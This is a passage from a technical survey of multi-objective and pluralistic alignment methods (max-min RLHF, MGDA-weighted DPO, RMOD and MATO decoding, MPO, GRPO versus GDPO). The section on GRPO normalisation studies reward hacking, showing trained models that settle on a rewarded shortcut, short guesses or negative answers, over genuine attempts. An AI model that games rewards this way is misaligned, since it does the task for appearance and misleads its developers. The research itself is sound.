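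A group's share of the training data is also a weak reason to give it more influence, because the annotators are often contractors who don't represent the users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a reward model trained on their pooled labels as following an implicit rule for combining preferences, rather than society's preferences. Max-min at least makes the rule explicit, and a group doesn't lose influence just because a developer hired fewer of its members.

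But ignoring group size seems unfair when the sizes reflect how many users hold each preference. Suppose 90% of users prefer response A and 10% prefer response B, and each user scores the preferred response 1 and the other 0. The table compares three ways of choosing between the responses, ignoring the KL penalty.

| Rule | How often the model gives B | Large group | Small group | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
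| Highest average | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Proportional | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Max-min | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Max-min would give the same result if the small group were 1% of users, or a single person. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a method closer to the proportional rule. It aims to give each group's favourite response a probability of at least some fixed fraction of that group's share of the population. It needs no group labels, because it works out which shares are consistent with the pooled comparisons. The comparisons don't always determine the shares exactly, so the result is only approximately proportional. The method also counts only each group's favourite, so it gives no extra weight to a second choice that everyone likes.

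### When one group dictates the policy

Max-min works worst when a group is very hard to satisfy. Suppose three equally large groups get rewards of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.20 from model X, and 0.40, 0.40 and 0.22 from model Y. Max-min picks Y, which halves the reward of two groups to give the third an extra 0.02.

Milder rules avoid this. Xiong and Singh study the family

$$\Big(\sum_g \alpha_g J_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

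where $J_g$ is the average reward for group $g$ and must be positive. Setting $p=1$ gives the ordinary weighted average. As $p$ falls, low rewards count for more, and at $p=-\infty$ only the lowest matters. At that point the group weights $\alpha_g$ no longer have any effect, which is why max-min ignores group size.

| $p$ | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | **0.60** | 0.34 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | **0.50** | 0.33 |
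| −1 | **0.40** | 0.31 |
| −5 | 0.25 | **0.27** |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.20 | **0.22** |

The geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare, still favours the worst off, but it doesn't sacrifice everyone else to give them a tiny gain. However, *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* notes that if one person has zero welfare, both Nash welfare and the minimum are zero, whatever happens to everyone else.

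Ramesh and colleagues instead mix the average loss and the worst group's loss, where $\chi$ is the weight on the worst group's loss. With five groups and $\chi=0.5$, each group gets between 10% and 60% of the total weight. In their simulations, raising $\chi$ lowered the worst group's loss and raised the average loss. They leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work, so the developer must still decide how much average performance to give up.

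Capping the weights would also reduce how much a group can gain by exaggerating. Suppose two groups each score their favourite response 1 and the other group's favourite 0, so max-min gives each response half the time. If the second group's annotators exaggerate their dislike of the first group's favourite by scoring it −1, max-min gives that response only a third of the time. The second group's true average then rises from 0.50 to 0.67, while the first group's falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

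Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that MaxMin-RLHF can reward this kind of dishonesty. They also prove that a single dishonest annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad under a method that maximises average welfare, though they don't prove this for MaxMin-RLHF. However, with $k$ annotators, any method that never rewards lying can be limited, in the worst case, to $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare.

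Under extra assumptions, they get nearly honest reports by taking the median of the annotators' reward parameters, since exaggerating an already extreme value doesn't move the median. But if 90% of annotators share one value, that value is the median, so this rule would not protect a minority as max-min does. Kim and colleagues cap the influence a group can gain by lying, based on the group's share of the population.

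### Groups with too little data

A small group's reward model may also be unreliable, because MaxMin-RLHF trains each group's reward model only on that group's comparisons. A group with 1% of 10,000 comparisons has only 100. If that group has the lowest reward, the policy trains on the least reliable reward model.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) measured the damage and tested a remedy. Their reward models share a layer trained on everyone's comparisons, with a small separate part for each group. In the film review task, both groups had some preference for short reviews, but the minority mainly wanted positive ones. On GSM8K word problems, both groups cared about correct answers, but the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted detailed, question-led reasoning. The table gives the minority's average score.

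| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared layer | GSM8K, MaxMin-RLHF | GSM8K, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | **0.687** | 0.239 | **0.310** |
| 5% | 0.628 | **0.690** | 0.137 | **0.288** |
| 10% | 0.647 | **0.706** | 0.194 | **0.293** |
| 20% | 0.673 | **0.725** | **0.296** | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true scores reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on GSM8K, so measurement error hurt performance even with a minority of 20%. The shared layer helped most when the minority was small. On GSM8K, separate reward models did better at 15% and 20%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own. The amount of data doesn't easily explain why MaxMin-RLHF scored lower at 5% than at 1%, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

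Even with better measurement, it is still unclear who belongs in which group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and replaces fixed groups with a collection of reward models that together reproduce the spread of opinion. Dividing people into smaller groups would reveal more disagreement, but it would leave less data for each group and make an extreme group more likely.

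Evaluations can also report either the average or the minimum score across groups. *APPA* (2026), which adapts group weights while training with PPO on preferences from separate groups, reports both. Each group's score is still an average over questions, so it can be high even when the model answers poorly on the few questions that the group cares about most.

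## Max-min in direct preference optimisation and at generation time

Most of the methods described so far train a policy on responses it generates during training, which requires a reward model for each objective and many rounds of sampling. Group Robust Preference Optimization avoids this with a version of DPO, but it weights groups of people rather than objectives. Vári-Kakas and colleagues weight objectives in the same way, and compare the Group DRO update against equal weights and against methods that set the weights from gradients. Other researchers solve the max-min problem during generation, without further training the models.

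### DPO with four objectives

The comparison uses UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each. Every response is rated from 1 to 5 on four objectives: instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. The four responses to a prompt make six pairs, and a pair goes into an objective's dataset if its two ratings for that objective differ. If one response is more helpful but less honest than another, it is preferred in the helpfulness data and rejected in the honesty data.

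Each objective has its own DPO loss $L_k$, and each training step uses a weighted sum of the gradients, $\sum_k c_k\nabla L_k$. Equal weighting fixes every $c_k$ at 1/4, while Group DRO moves weight towards the objective with the highest loss.

This removes the need for PPO's sampling, critic and reward models. It also makes the objectives easier to compare, because all the losses have the same formula and start at about 0.69. However, a DPO loss only measures how well the model ranks existing responses. A model can learn to rank the more honest of two responses first and still write dishonest ones, and the losses that Group DRO uses would not reflect this. The pairs also discard the size of each difference, so ratings of 5 and 1 count the same as ratings of 3 and 2.

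### Four gradients against one

Group DRO sets its weights from the losses and ignores gradient directions. Vári-Kakas and colleagues illustrate the problem with four objectives whose gradients roughly agree and a fifth, such as harmlessness, whose gradient conflicts with them.

For example, suppose that the five losses are equal and their gradients have the same length. The first four gradients point the same way, and the fifth, for harmlessness, is at 120 degrees to them. With equal weights, a small step improves each of the first four objectives at 70% of the rate that training on it alone would achieve, and makes harmlessness worse at 20% of that rate. Group DRO takes the same step, because its weights stay equal when the losses are equal.

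Once harmlessness has fallen behind, Group DRO starts to raise its weight, but harmlessness keeps getting worse until that weight reaches a third of the total. This takes about 140 updates if the harmlessness loss stays 0.05 above the others and the step size is 0.1.

The Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) acts before any loss has risen. It chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

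$$\min_{c\in\Delta}\Big\|\sum_k c_k\nabla L_k\Big\|.$$

Following this gradient downhill gives the same direction as maximising the smallest improvement on any objective,

$$\max_{\|d\|\le 1}\ \min_k\ \langle -\nabla L_k,\, d\rangle.$$

In the example, harmlessness gets half the weight and the other four objectives get an eighth each. All five improve at 25% of the full rate.

MGDA therefore applies max-min to the improvement in each step, whereas Group DRO applies it to the losses themselves. This matters at the end of training, because MGDA stops wherever no direction improves every objective, even if harmlessness is far behind the others. Group DRO would keep improving harmlessness even if the other objectives got worse.

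### Correcting for the size of the gradients

Plain MGDA gives more weight to shorter gradients. If two gradients are perpendicular and one is ten times as long as the other, the short one gets 99% of the weight. An objective that has almost finished improving has a short gradient, so it can get nearly all the weight and stall progress on the other objectives.

One remedy is to rescale every gradient to the same length, but an almost finished objective then counts as much as one that has barely started. The variant that Vári-Kakas and colleagues propose, MGDA-Decoupled, divides each gradient by its loss instead:

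$$\min_{c\in\Delta}\Big\|\sum_k c_k\frac{\nabla L_k}{L_k}\Big\|.$$

It then applies the resulting weights to the original gradients. Dividing a loss by the length of its gradient gives a rough estimate of how far the parameters must move for that loss to reach zero. For example, a loss of 2 with a slope of 0.5 would reach zero after a distance of 4 if the slope stayed constant. Objectives with larger estimated distances tend to get more weight. The estimate assumes that every loss can fall to nearly zero, which isn't true when the ratings behind a loss are inconsistent.

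Switching back to the original gradients also removes MGDA's guarantee that a small step makes no objective worse. Suppose two objectives have losses of 0.7 and 0.6, and their gradients, after division by the losses, have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.9. MGDA then gives each objective half the weight. But the first objective's original gradient is a sixth longer than the second's, which is enough to make the second objective slightly worse. DPO losses are usually close together, so this may rarely matter.

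The earlier two-variable test shows why the scaling can help. At the start, the two losses are almost equal, but the steeper one's gradient is about eight times as long as the other's.

| Method | Steps to get within 0.01 of the solution |
|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 265 |
| MGDA with gradients of equal length | 319 |
| Group DRO | 823 |
| Equal weights | 1,201 |
| Plain MGDA | did not get there |

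The steeper loss is zero everywhere on a circle. When plain MGDA reached that circle, the steeper loss had almost no gradient, so it got nearly all the weight and progress on the other loss stopped. Since the two losses share a solution, the test measures speed, not which compromise a method would reach. Group DRO used a step size of 0.01, and a larger one might have been faster.

### Results on UltraFeedback

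Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained two small instruction-tuned models, Google's Gemma-2-2b-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. GPT-4o compared their answers with the highest-rated response to each prompt in the dataset, overall and on each objective. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points. The "worst" columns show the result for the lowest-scoring objective, and "summed ratings" means ordinary DPO on pairs ranked by their total rating.

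| Method | Gemma overall | Gemma worst | Qwen overall | Qwen worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.8 | 4.7 | −64.1 | −61.4 |
| Summed ratings | 14.6 | 4.7 | −62.3 | −58.8 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | 5.2 | −60.1 | −57.4 |
| Group DRO | 15.3 | 5.3 | −60.9 | −57.7 |
| MGDA, equal lengths | 14.4 | 4.7 | −60.1 | −56.8 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | **16.0** | **5.6** | **−59.4** | −57.1 |

Group DRO did almost as well as equal weights. Its worst objective was 0.1 points better on Gemma and 0.3 points worse on Qwen, so the max-min update did not clearly improve even the worst objective, which it is designed to improve.

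Every method improved overall quality significantly on Qwen, but only MGDA-Decoupled did so on Gemma, by 2.3 points before rounding. These tests compare each method with the starting model, so they don't show that MGDA-Decoupled is better than equal weights. MGDA-Decoupled scored higher than equal weights on all four objectives for both models, but by only 0.3 to 1.4 points, and another training run could change gaps that small.

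The dataset may be partly responsible, because honesty and truthfulness overlap a lot and all four objectives use the same responses. Their gradients therefore probably conflict less often than those for helpfulness and harmlessness would. Vári-Kakas and colleagues also needed a strong KL penalty to keep training stable, and that pulls all the gradients in a similar direction. Computing the MGDA weights added negligible time with four objectives, though this time grows with the square of the number of objectives.

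### Objectives that conflict more often

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested gradient-based weighting on two objectives that conflict much more strongly, quality and conciseness. Their data consists of 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and people preferred the longer summary in 60% of the pairs.

The RACO method starts from the developer's weights. It computes the weighted gradient, then corrects it by searching within a limited distance for the update that maximises the smallest improvement across the objectives. The correction can still favour a low-priority objective too much, so RACO caps each objective's correction weight at the developer's weight for it. With developer weights of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on conciseness, correction weights of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.3 and 0.2, which reduces the share of conciseness in the correction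 from 70% to 40%.

With a weight of 0.8 on quality, DPO with fixed weights improved how well Llama-3.1-8B ranked summaries by quality but not by conciseness, while RACO improved both. Chen and colleagues also varied the weights from 0.2 to 0.8 and found that RACO's results lay outside the curve for fixed weights. Comparing against a range of weightings is a better test than beating a single one.

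They then trained four Qwen and Gemma models on helpfulness and harmlessness, again with several weightings. GPT-5.1, which put harmlessness first, judged the answers at three of these weightings for each model. It preferred RACO to fixed weights in ten of the twelve comparisons, with win rates from 48% to 70%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 prompts, which would give each a margin of error of about 11 points, but the overall pattern favours RACO. This suggests that gradient conflicts are worth handling when they are common. Lu and Jiang found few such conflicts on mathematics problems, where MGDA didn't prevent interference.

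### Choosing the weights while the model writes

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) presents Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. RMOD builds each response from short blocks of tokens and solves for new worst-case reward weights before adding each block.

The method needs a *value function* for each objective, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. Let $V_k(z)$ be the prediction for objective $k$ if the next block is $z$. The problem at each step is

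$$\max_\pi\ \min_{w\in\Delta}\ \lambda\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[V_k(z)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\lambda$ plays the role of $1/\beta$, so a larger value lets the policy move further from the reference model. For fixed weights, the best policy multiplies each block's reference probability by $e^{\lambda\sum_k w_kV_k(z)}$ and rescales. Substituting this policy leaves a convex problem in the weights alone:

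$$\min_{w\in\Delta}\ \log\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_k w_kV_k(z)\Big)\Big].$$

As in training, only the objectives with the lowest expected value can have positive weight at the solution.

There are far too many possible blocks to calculate this exactly, so RMOD approximates it. With the settings from the main experiment, it repeats four steps:

1. The unchanged model writes 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each.
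2. The value functions score every candidate on every objective.
3. Starting from equal weights, a fixed number of multiplicative updates move the weights towards the solution.
4. The candidate with the highest weighted value becomes the next part of the response.

Suppose two candidates are equally likely. The first has predicted scores of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the second has 0.3 and 0.7. Equal weights select the first. With $\lambda=5$, the worst-case weights are 0.35 on helpfulness and 0.65 on harmlessness, which select the second.

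In this example, the exact solution concentrates the weights on fewer objectives when $\lambda$ is smaller. With $\lambda=0.5$, harmlessness gets all the weight, because the policy can't move far enough for harmlessness to overtake helpfulness. With $\lambda=10$, harmlessness gets 0.60. Son and colleagues say that a larger $\lambda$ concentrates the weights more, and they saw this in their experiments, probably because the updates are smaller when $\lambda$ is small, so a fixed number of them leaves the weights close to equal. The published update also weights each candidate by its probability under the model, which counts that probability twice, since likely blocks already appear more often among the candidates.

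RMOD balances the objectives separately for each prompt, while Fast RL balances averages over many prompts. Balancing per prompt is better for someone who asks a single question, but, as described earlier, the weights can move towards helpfulness on dangerous requests that the model should refuse.

### What RMOD gains and costs

The main experiment used Gemma-2-2b-it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. In the table, the reward is the lower of the two objectives. A response counts as a win if the lower of its two GPT-4o scores exceeds that of the unmodified model's response. The distilled version is the same model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses to 16,000 prompts.

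| Method | Worst-case reward | Worst-case wins | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 1.27 | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Same procedure, equal weights | 1.12 | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| Distilled RMOD | 1.00 | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 0.78 | 54.6% | 0.32 |
| DPO, equal weights | 0.39 | 52.8% | 0.32 |

Worst-case weights clearly raised the reward the method optimised. But with 1,024 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the 1.5-point lead over equal weights may be due to chance. Most of the advantage over GRPO and DPO came from choosing among 16 candidates at every step.

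The GRPO baseline was also probably poor. It had drifted extremely far from the original model, with a KL divergence of 336, compared with 8.5 for distilled RMOD. The results don't show that RMOD would beat well-tuned reinforcement learning.

Another experiment suggests that a faulty reward model can undermine a max-min rule. Son and colleagues had the model write 16 complete responses and used the reward models to pick one. Picking the response with the highest minimum reward gave a worst-case win rate of 52.6%, compared with 57% for picking by the average reward and 58.5% for picking by helpfulness alone. They suspect that selection was exploiting errors in the harmlessness reward model. RMOD's value functions learn from the same reward models, so RMOD could have the same problem.

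In one published example, the user asks the model what the ugliest part of its body is. With equal weights, the model replies that a language model has no body and that true beauty lies in kindness. This response scores 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. RMOD's response adds advice about beauty standards and suggests seeking support for body image problems. It scores 1.41 for harmlessness and 1.15 for helpfulness. The lower score rises a lot, but the user hadn't mentioned a body image problem, so a human reader might not find the extra advice helpful.

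RMOD's lowest reward across ten values, such as autonomy and compassion, was still higher than that of equal weights, although both fell as the number of values grew.

RMOD skips reinforcement learning and leaves the model unchanged, so a developer can adjust $\lambda$ or drop an objective without retraining the model. But each response takes about ten times as long to generate. Solving for the weights adds less than 5% to the time the equal-weight version takes, so nearly all the extra time comes from generating and scoring the candidates. The value functions also need training, which took about eight hours per pass through the data on one A100 GPU. Distillation restores the normal speed, but it builds the weights into the model again.

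### Starting from the user's weights

Some users do care more about one objective than another, and strict max-min ignores this. MATO, which Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, designed for personalised answers, lets the weights move while the model writes but keeps them near the ones the user chose. If $\hat R_k$ is the score for preference $k$ so far, the weights solve

$$\min_{w\in\Delta}\ \sum_k w_k\hat R_k + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,w^{\text{user}}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_k \propto w_k^{\text{user}}\,e^{-\hat R_k/\tau}.$$

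Suppose a user puts 0.7 on expertise and 0.3 on accessibility, and the answer so far scores 2 and 1. With $\tau=1$, the weights become 0.46 and 0.54. A larger $\tau$ would keep them closer to the user's choice. The formula gives the solution directly, without repeated updates.

MATO has no reward models or value functions either. It runs the model with and without an instruction such as "use concise language" and measures how much more probable the instruction makes each token. Text that becomes more probable counts as satisfying the preference. This works for any preference that a user can describe, but the score is limited by how well the model interprets the instruction, and an instruction to be truthful does not supply facts the model lacks. The scores also add up over tokens, so in a long answer the gap between the scores for different preferences can grow large enough to overwhelm the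 user's weights.

To choose the next token, MATO applies the current weights to the model's predictions under the separate instructions and combines them with its prediction under one prompt that contains all the instructions. It then strengthens the combined signal with 80 small optimisation steps.

Luo and colleagues tested this on 945 questions with four equally weighted preferences each. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference. For Qwen3-8B, the average score on the worst preference was 2.34 without instructions, 3.23 with all the preferences in the prompt, and 3.42 with MATO. The best competing method reached 3.39. Tests on a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, isolate the effect of moving the weights:

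| Version of MATO | Fixed user weights | Moving weights |
|---|---|---|
| Without the 80 steps | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| With the 80 steps | 1.80 | 1.87 |

Moving the weights helped in both cases, but most of the gain disappeared when the other optimisation was already in use.

MATO takes 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a model trained by reinforcement learning on weighted rewards, but training that model took 144 hours in the same study. If both used the same hardware, MATO's extra generation time would exceed the training time saved after about 4.7 million tokens, or roughly 9,400 answers of 500 tokens. MATO therefore makes most sense when preferences change often.

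### Mixing separately trained policies

If a developer already has one model for each objective, it's possible to combine them without training another. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, do this with Mixing Preference Optimization. Let $\pi_k$ be a specialist policy trained on reward $r_k$ with a KL penalty, so that ideally $\pi_k \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_k/\beta}$. Raising each specialist to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

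$$\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)\Big).$$

The right side is the policy that training on a fixed weighted sum would produce. MPO can therefore reach any fixed weighting by mixing, and only has to find the max-min weights. These minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\sum_y\prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k}\Big].$$

The algorithm estimates the gradient from 40 responses to a prompt, sampled from the reference model. It then applies a mirror descent update with a step size of 0.02 and averages the weights over the run. The formula requires dividing by each sampled response's reference probability, but the published pseudocode omits this step.

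Before comparing the rewards, Wang and colleagues subtract from each one the best value its specialist could achieve after the KL penalty. This leaves $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$ for objective $k$, so the max-min policy minimises the largest KL divergence from any specialist. This is a form of the regret criterion discussed earlier, and the specialists provide the best attainable values it needs. The subtraction also removes the arbitrary zero points of the reward models.

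For example, suppose one specialist gives a cautious answer 90% of the time and another gives it 20%. With weights of 0.48 on the first and 0.52 on the second, the mixed policy gives it 58% of the time, which makes the two divergences equal.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues used DPO to train three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one to be helpful, one to be harmless and one to be humorous. They compared the mixture with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which averages the three models' parameters with equal weights. The table gives win rates against the starting model, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges.

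| KL coefficient | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | **46.3** |
| 0.5 | Reward Soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | **53.1** |

MPO had the highest minimum in both settings. Its lead was only 1.5 points with the weaker KL penalty, and all three methods made the model less helpful there. With the stronger penalty, MPO beat MaxMin-RLHF by 7 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method solves the max-min problem, because MaxMin-RLHF used ready-made reward models while MPO's specialists were trained on preference data.

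One result suggests that the win rates are noisy. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, the weight on the humorous specialist was almost zero, so the mixture consisted mainly of the helpful and harmless specialists. Those two won only 39.1% and 46.3% of comparisons on humour, but the mixture won 54.1%.

A smaller experiment compared MPO with other fixed mixtures on film reviews that should be positive and short. MPO put 0.386 of the weight on sentiment, and this weighting scored better on the max-min objective than any of six weights spaced evenly from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the search for weights works.

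MPO avoids the instability and computation of another reinforcement learning run, but it requires a good specialist for every objective, all trained from the same reference model with the same KL coefficient. The specialists must stay in memory, and every specialist with positive weight must run to generate each token. The formula applies to whole responses, so mixing the specialists' predictions one token at a time only approximates it. Adding an objective means training another specialist and solving for the weights again.

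## What changes under GRPO: normalised rewards and worst-task training

Fast RL and MaxMin-RLHF train with PPO, where halving a reward's weight halves its contribution to the composite reward. Many newer experiments use GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. It then divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards, which can cancel a weight completely.

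### When a weight has no effect

Suppose a model writes two responses to each prompt and can earn one point for correctness and one for format. On one prompt the totals are 0 and 1, and on another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 both times, because it subtracts the group's mean from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) uses this example to argue that GRPO loses information, since a response that earns both points should get a larger advantage than one that earns a single point.

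The same thing happens to weights. Suppose a developer rewards correctness and brevity, and the model writes eight responses in each group. In one group, one response is correct but long, three are wrong but short, and four are wrong and long. In another, all eight are wrong, with three short and five long. The table gives the advantages for two choices of weights.

| Group | Weight on brevity | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
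|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct | 0.5 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One correct | 0.1 | +2.61 | −0.17 | −0.52 |
| None correct | 0.5 | | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| None correct | 0.1 | | +1.29 | −0.77 |

In the first group, the lower weight works as intended, and GRPO now slightly discourages short wrong answers. In the second group, the lower weight has no effect because every reward is either 0 or the brevity weight. The weight therefore scales both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage and cancels, so even a weight of 0.001 would give the same advantages.

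How often this happens depends on how hard the prompts are. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight answers contain no correct one. In those groups, the brevity reward alone determines the update, and normalisation scales that reward to full size whatever its weight.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for a policy with three options on a single prompt. In the simplest case, a shortcut always earns the brevity reward and never the correctness reward. An honest attempt earns the correctness reward with a fixed probability and never the brevity reward. The third option earns nothing. If the rewards have equal weights and the shortcut earns its reward more reliably than the attempt does, the policy always ends up choosing the shortcut, even if it starts out mostly making attempts.

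For unequal weights, they enumerated every possible group of eight responses and followed the average update. The table shows how large the brevity weight can be, as a fraction of the correctness weight, before training favours the shortcut.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | No division by the spread | GRPO, starting with 85% attempts | GRPO, starting with 10% attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
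| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | none | none |

"None" means the shortcut won at every fraction tested, down to 0.001. Without the division, attempts win over the shortcut if their average reward is higher. GRPO tolerates larger weights than this rule does when attempts usually succeed, but on hard prompts no tested weight stops the shortcut from winning. The analysis leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and it treats one prompt in isolation. In a real model, training on easy prompts also affects the answers to hard ones.

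### Low weights in real training runs

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems. They paired a reward for correctness with either a reward for staying under 200 tokens or a deliberately flawed reward for any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the right answers are negative. The table gives the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in four tries.

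| Training rewards | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Second reward only if correct | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

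Reducing the second weight to 0.1 prevented the collapse in only one of the four cases, which used the larger model. With the smaller model and the negative-answer reward, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 led to almost 100% negative answers, and lower weights only delayed this.

These results fit the cancellation argument but don't rule out other explanations. Li and colleagues also tried GRPO without the division, but only at equal weights, where it collapsed too. The most direct test would have been to lower the weight as well, since their own analysis implies that, without the division, a low enough weight should work on any prompt that the model sometimes solves.

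The last row of the table shows the paper's own method, Trust-Anchored Gating. A wrong answer gets no reward, a correct one gets half the maximum, and a correct one that also meets the second objective gets the full reward. A short answer therefore gets nothing unless it is also correct. With the brevity reward, the models scored 3 to 5 percentage points lower than when trained on correctness alone, but their responses were 33% and 44% shorter.

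The developer doesn't have to say which reward comes first, because the method trains briefly on each reward alone and prioritises the one that moves the model least from its starting point. The method chose correctness in every test, though Li and colleagues warn that a reward that moves the model only a little isn't necessarily trustworthy. The gate, like a safety limit, only makes sense if one objective should come before the others.

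Taking the minimum of the two rewards within each response was much less effective. With the brevity reward, it scored 0.142 and 0.219, because the models learned to guess in about nine tokens. A bare guess is always short and occasionally right, so it is rewarded often enough for training to reinforce it.

### GDPO: normalise first, then combine

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), from NVIDIA, changes the order of the steps. It normalises each reward within the group and only then applies the weights:

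$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}.$$

It then normalises these sums once more across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Runs without this last step occasionally failed to converge.

In the example with totals of 0 and 1, only one reward varies, so the advantages before the batch step are −1 and +1. With totals of 0 and 2, both rewards vary and the advantages are −2 and +2. In the group of eight with no correct answers, a brevity weight of 0.1 now gives short responses +0.13 instead of +1.29. The batch step divides every prompt's advantages by the same number, so a reward with a low weight still has less influence, unless brevity is the only reward that varies in the batch.

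GDPO does not recover every difference that GRPO loses. The plain-language summary of *GDPO* gives the example of an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one, which GRPO can score identically. If a group contains only these two kinds of response, equal-weight GDPO also gives them all an advantage of zero, because each response succeeds on exactly one reward and its two normalised rewards cancel. The same happens in the paper's example of three responses whose two rewards are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), although the paper says that GDPO would give non-zero advantages there.

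### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, 0 or 1, checked the format. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7% and 76.3%. With the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's advantage was 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in formatting.

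They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. It reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its answers had the right format. This may be because the format reward is small compared with the correctness reward. When only the format varies within a group, the division scales that small difference up to the same size as differences in correctness. Without the division, it stays small. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore help the model learn a reward with a small range, for the same reason that it can cancel the effect of a low weight.

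The mathematics experiments rewarded answers for being correct and for being at most 4,000 tokens long. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the percentage of answers over the length limit on AIME 2024, the hardest of the five test sets.

| Model | Original: correct / too long | GRPO: correct / too long | GDPO: correct / too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
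| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all fifteen combinations of model and test set. It was also more accurate on all five test sets with the smallest model, but GRPO was more accurate on two of the five with each of the other two models. The gaps of 2 to 3 points on AIME 2024 with the larger models amount to less than one of the test's 30 problems.

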